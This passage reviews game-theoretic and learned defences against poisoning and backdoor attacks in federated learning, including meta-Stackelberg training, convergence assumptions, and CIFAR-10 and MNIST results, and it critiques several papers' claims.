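One adversary therefore directs all the compromised clients, even though their aims differ. This can misrepresent cases where two separate attackers control the clients. For example, if the backdoor's target label is "truck", a model that labels every image "truck" is ideal for the single adversary, because the backdoor loss is zero and the ordinary loss is high. A real backdoor attacker would have no use for such a model.

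A good backdoor barely changes the ordinary loss, so the server's reward also needs a correction for backdoors. For training against backdoors, the 2023 report gives the server extra reward if the model resists simulated triggers.

The experiments restrict coordination further by making all clients under the same attacker take the same action. This rules out attacks that need two different false updates, like the one on the simpler version of Krum. The experiments therefore test planning over time more than cooperation between clients.

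### Committing to a way of adapting

The server's policy is a neural network with weights θ that takes the current model as input and outputs the defence. In a Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium, the server chooses θ to maximise its average reward over the attack types, assuming each type responds as well as it can to θ. The server then keeps θ fixed for the whole run, even if the attacker's behaviour reveals its type.

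Li and colleagues propose a meta-Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the server also commits to a way of improving θ. After observing some rounds, it switches to

θ′ = θ + η · (estimated gradient of its reward)

and the attacker's best response is to θ′. The server therefore looks for the θ that will do best after this adjustment, which may differ from the θ that does best without it.

For example, suppose θ is a single setting, such as how strictly the server clips updates, and two fixed attacks are equally likely. The loss is θ² under the first and 3(θ − 1)² under the second. If the server cannot adapt, its best choice is θ = 0.75, with an average loss of 0.375. If it can take one gradient step with η = 0.1 after encountering the attack, starting from 0.75 gives an average loss of 0.195, while starting from 0.43 gives the lowest possible average, 0.137. The best starting point is further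 from the second attack's ideal setting because the step removes a larger share of the error under that attack.

### Training against simulated attackers

The server prepares its starting policy before federated training begins. It simulates a small system of 10 clients, using a generative model to turn 100 or 200 real examples into a much larger imitation dataset. It then repeats these steps 100 times:

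1. Draw ten attacks from the list of types.
2. For each attack, improve a copy of the starting policy by playing simulated rounds against it.
3. Train the attacker against the improved copy.
4. Go back to the starting policy and improve a new copy against the stronger attacker.
5. Move the starting policy towards the average of the new copies.

The last step uses a shortcut called Reptile, which avoids calculating second derivatives. To keep the search manageable, the policy sets only three numbers: the length at which the server clips updates, the fraction that the trimmed mean discards, and the strength of the clean-up.

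Once real training starts, the server keeps adjusting the policy for 50 rounds on MNIST or 100 on CIFAR-10. It can't measure the clients' true loss, so it estimates its reward from generated images and from images it reconstructs from the clients' gradients. Li and colleagues blur the reconstructions and argue that this protects privacy, but reconstructing private images from gradients is a well-known privacy attack.

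### What the convergence theorem assumes

Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds an approximate first-order equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither player can improve much by a small change, though a large change might still help. To reach a tolerance of ε, the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² policy updates, each based on about 1/ε⁴ simulated runs. Halving ε multiplies the total number of runs by 64. The theorem applies to a version that calculates second derivatives, but the experiments use Reptile, which does not.

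The theorem assumes that the game is strictly competitive, which means that

server's reward = c · (attacker's reward) + d

with c negative and the same c and d for every type. Since the server's reward formula is the same for all types, every attacker must then have the same aim. The theorem doesn't cover a server that is unsure whether it faces a backdoor or an attack on accuracy.

A second assumption, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, causes a more basic problem. It implies that wherever a reward's gradient is zero, the reward is at its maximum. Li and colleagues impose it on both players' rewards as functions of the attacker's policy φ. If the attacker's reward is −φ² and the server's is φ², both gradients are zero at φ = 0. The attacker's reward is at its maximum there, but the server's is at its minimum, which violates the condition.

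The same conflict arises in every strictly competitive game where the attacker's policy is unrestricted, as the proof assumes it is. Both conditions can hold only if the attacker's policy does not affect the rewards. Imposing the condition on the attacker's reward alone might repair the proof. As published, the theorem gives no guarantee for a game in which the attack affects the rewards, so support for the method has to come from experiments.

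### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The experiments used 100 clients, and the server sampled 10% of them in each round. The adversary controlled between 5 and 20 clients, depending on the attack. The table shows average results on CIFAR-10 after 500 rounds under two mixed attacks. The first combines reversed updates with a backdoor. The second combines updates designed to defeat robust rules with a backdoor whose trigger is split among the compromised clients.

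| Defence | Accuracy, first attack | Backdoor success, first attack | Accuracy, second attack | Backdoor success, second attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 31.0% | 82.2% | 11.2% | 18.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 64.2% | 100% | 64.4% | 73.1% |
| FLTrust | 69.1% | 100% | 70.1% | 76.2% |
| Median with clipping | 51.0% | 57.8% | 48.4% | 63.4% |
| FLTrust with neuron clipping | 68.2% | 2.7% | 60.3% | 84.2% |
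| Learned policy | 69.5% | 0.3% | 69.3% | 21.4% |

The learned policy has the best overall result under both attacks, even though Li and colleagues tuned the two clipping defences by hand. Its training in simulation included each component attack, but not the combinations. Because this policy comes from a simpler version of the method, which trains only against fixed attacks, the table is evidence for learning and adapting a defence but does not test the value of anticipating an attacker's best response.

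The full method helps most against attackers that use reinforcement learning to plan over many rounds. In the 2023 report, the method reached about 90% accuracy on MNIST and 70% on CIFAR-10 against such an attacker. Li and colleagues found that the simpler version adapted only slowly on MNIST and failed to adapt on CIFAR-10.

A learned backdoor attack on MNIST succeeded 21.0% of the time against the full method, compared with 99.0% against Krum and 89.9% against CRFL, a defence that clips the model and adds noise. Against the backdoor with a shared trigger, the full method did no better than CRFL (22.6% and 21.5%).

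These tests probably understate what an adaptive attacker could do. The learned backdoor attacker trained against the server's starting policy before round 1, so it could not prepare for the adapted policy. In a meta-Stackelberg equilibrium, the attacker responds to the adapted policy. A harder test would let the attacker simulate the server's adaptation.

### Attacks the server never simulated

Li and colleagues also tested the full method against an attack on accuracy that was missing from its simulations. It did only slightly worse than the simpler version, which had trained on simulations of that attack. In the 2023 report, the gap was under five percentage points near the end of training.

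Unknown backdoors were harder to defend against. When the server knew the target class but not the trigger, the backdoor still worked nearly 50% of the time at the end of training. When it knew the trigger but not the target class, results were unstable because the policy sometimes defended the wrong class. Reconstructing client images and searching the model for triggers improved both results, with the loss of privacy already described.

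The method's theoretical guarantee for unseen attacks is weak. It bounds the difference in reward by the total variation distance between the distributions of training runs under the old and new attacks. This distance is the most that any event's probability differs between the two distributions, so it is at most 1.

Suppose the server simulated an attack that uses a fixed formula to compute its updates from the current model, and the real attacker sends the same vectors lengthened by 1%. Given the same model, the two attacks never send the same update, so the distance between them is 1, although they probably do almost the same damage. The guarantee then allows the server's reward to change by its whole possible range.

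### When committing first changes the outcome

In a one-round zero-sum game, the server loses nothing by announcing its move probabilities. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that discounted zero-sum games over many rounds also have a value if there are finitely many states and moves and both players see the state. In these games, the server can announce its move probabilities for every state and lose nothing, as long as it keeps its random draws secret.

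The defence in the experiments doesn't draw its settings at random. Its learning algorithm, TD3, produces a policy with one action for each state, so an adversary that knows the policy also knows the settings in advance. In the two-by-two damage table, being predictable in this way raises the damage from 0.518 to 0.7.

When the game is not zero-sum, committing first can help the server. In the vehicle game, an attack succeeds with probability 0.8 without the defence and 0.2 with it. Attacking lowers the adversary's payoff by 0.5, and defending adds 0.15 to the server's loss. If both sides move at the same time, the server defends half the time and its expected loss is 0.2.

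If the server commits first to defending 51% of the time, an attack succeeds with probability 0.494. This is less than the 0.5 the attacker gives up by attacking, so the attacker does not attack. The server loses only the 0.15 it gives up each time it defends, about 0.077 on average. The commitment has to be binding, because once the attacks stop, the server would do better by not defending.

This advantage depends on the attacker responding rationally. A saboteur who doesn't care what it loses by attacking will attack anyway, and the server then loses 0.494 + 0.077, or about 0.57, compared with 0.35 if it had always defended. An attacker who doesn't respond optimally, whether mistaken or fanatical, can do more damage than the server planned for, except in a zero-sum game, where it can only do less. A server planning against backdoors therefore needs to check its policy against attackers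 with other payoffs, even if the policy is optimal against the expected attacker.

### What memory adds to a fresh random draw

If the same damage table applies in every round, remembering earlier rounds can't improve the server's guarantee. In this table, rule 1 suffers 0.9 from attack A and 0.2 from attack B, while rule 2 suffers 0.3 from A and 0.7 from B. An adversary that uses A with probability 5/11 in each round, and B otherwise, does average damage of at least 0.518 no matter what the server remembers.

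Adapting between rounds can help a lot against a weaker adversary. If the attacker can only carry out B, a server that draws from the equilibrium mix in every round suffers 0.518 on average. If the server recognises the attack after ten rounds and switches to rule 1, its average over 100 rounds falls to 0.23.

But an adversary can exploit a server that adapts this way by using B for 20 rounds and then switching to A. If the server stays with rule 1, the average damage is 0.79, worse than the 0.7 it could have guaranteed by always using rule 2.

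The server can limit this risk by using Hedge, which shifts weight towards moves that have done well, during real training. Over 100 rounds with two rules, Hedge's expected damage is at most 0.06 above that of the best single rule in hindsight. The expected damage is therefore at most 0.26 if the adversary always uses B, and at most 0.58 whatever the adversary does.

After each round, the server would need to know how much damage each rule would have suffered, but it can only estimate this. If it did know, it could also respond to attacks it had never simulated. For example, attack C does 0.727 damage to the equilibrium mix but only 0.6 to rule 1, so a server that kept observing the damage would move towards rule 1.

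Neither Hedge nor a fresh draw accounts for how the current round's choice affects later models. In the example where honest training halves the error each round, a server that is judged only on the final model should save its most cautious rule for the last rounds, because later training will repair most of the earlier damage. A policy trained on whole runs can learn this kind of timing.

### Learning which rule to use

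*FedStrategist* also adapts during training, but with a much simpler method. In each round, its agent chooses the plain average, the median or Krum after looking at three signals: how much the lengths of the updates vary, how similar their directions are, and how long their average is. For each rule, it predicts a reward from these signals and adds a bonus for rules it has tried less. It then uses the rule with the highest total. The reward is

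(change in accuracy) − λ · (cost of the rule)

with accuracy measured on a small dataset at the server. The costs are 0.1 for the plain average, 0.4 for the median and 0.8 for Krum.

The tests used CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, five of them compromised. In the loud attack, the compromised clients enlarged their updates. In the disguised attack, they matched their updates to the average length of the honest ones, so the first signal did not flag them. The table gives final accuracy.

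| Setting | Plain average | Median | Krum | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very different data, loud attack | 20.2% | 27.4% | 10.0% | 28.7% |
| Moderately different data, disguised attack | 39.4% | 33.3% | 21.4% | 38.8% |
| Similar data, loud attack | 43.3% | 44.4% | 40.0% | 44.3% |

The agent did better than every fixed rule only in the first row, although *FedStrategist* claims that it does better than any single rule. In each of the other two rows, a fixed rule did slightly better. The agent still came close to the best rule in all three settings without knowing in advance which rule that would be, which is useful.

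The explanation for the second row is less convincing. The paper describes the model trained with the plain average as compromised and the agent as cautious, but the agent chose the plain average in 94% of rounds. Accuracy is the only measure of harm the paper reports, and the plain average had the highest accuracy.

Raising λ pushes the agent towards the plain average, because λ penalizes the robust rules more, although the paper presents higher values as more cautious. λ made almost no difference in the tests, where the agent chose the plain average in 92% of rounds at λ = 0.1 and in 94% at λ = 2.

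The agent has no model of the attacker. It treats each round's reward as the result of that round's choice, and the adversary can influence the agent's signals. *FedStrategist* leaves attacks on several signals at once to future work. An adversary that could predict the agent's choice would be in the same position as one that sees the server's rule before attacking. In StratFL, by contrast, Twarakavi and Nadendla let the attacker adapt during training as well.
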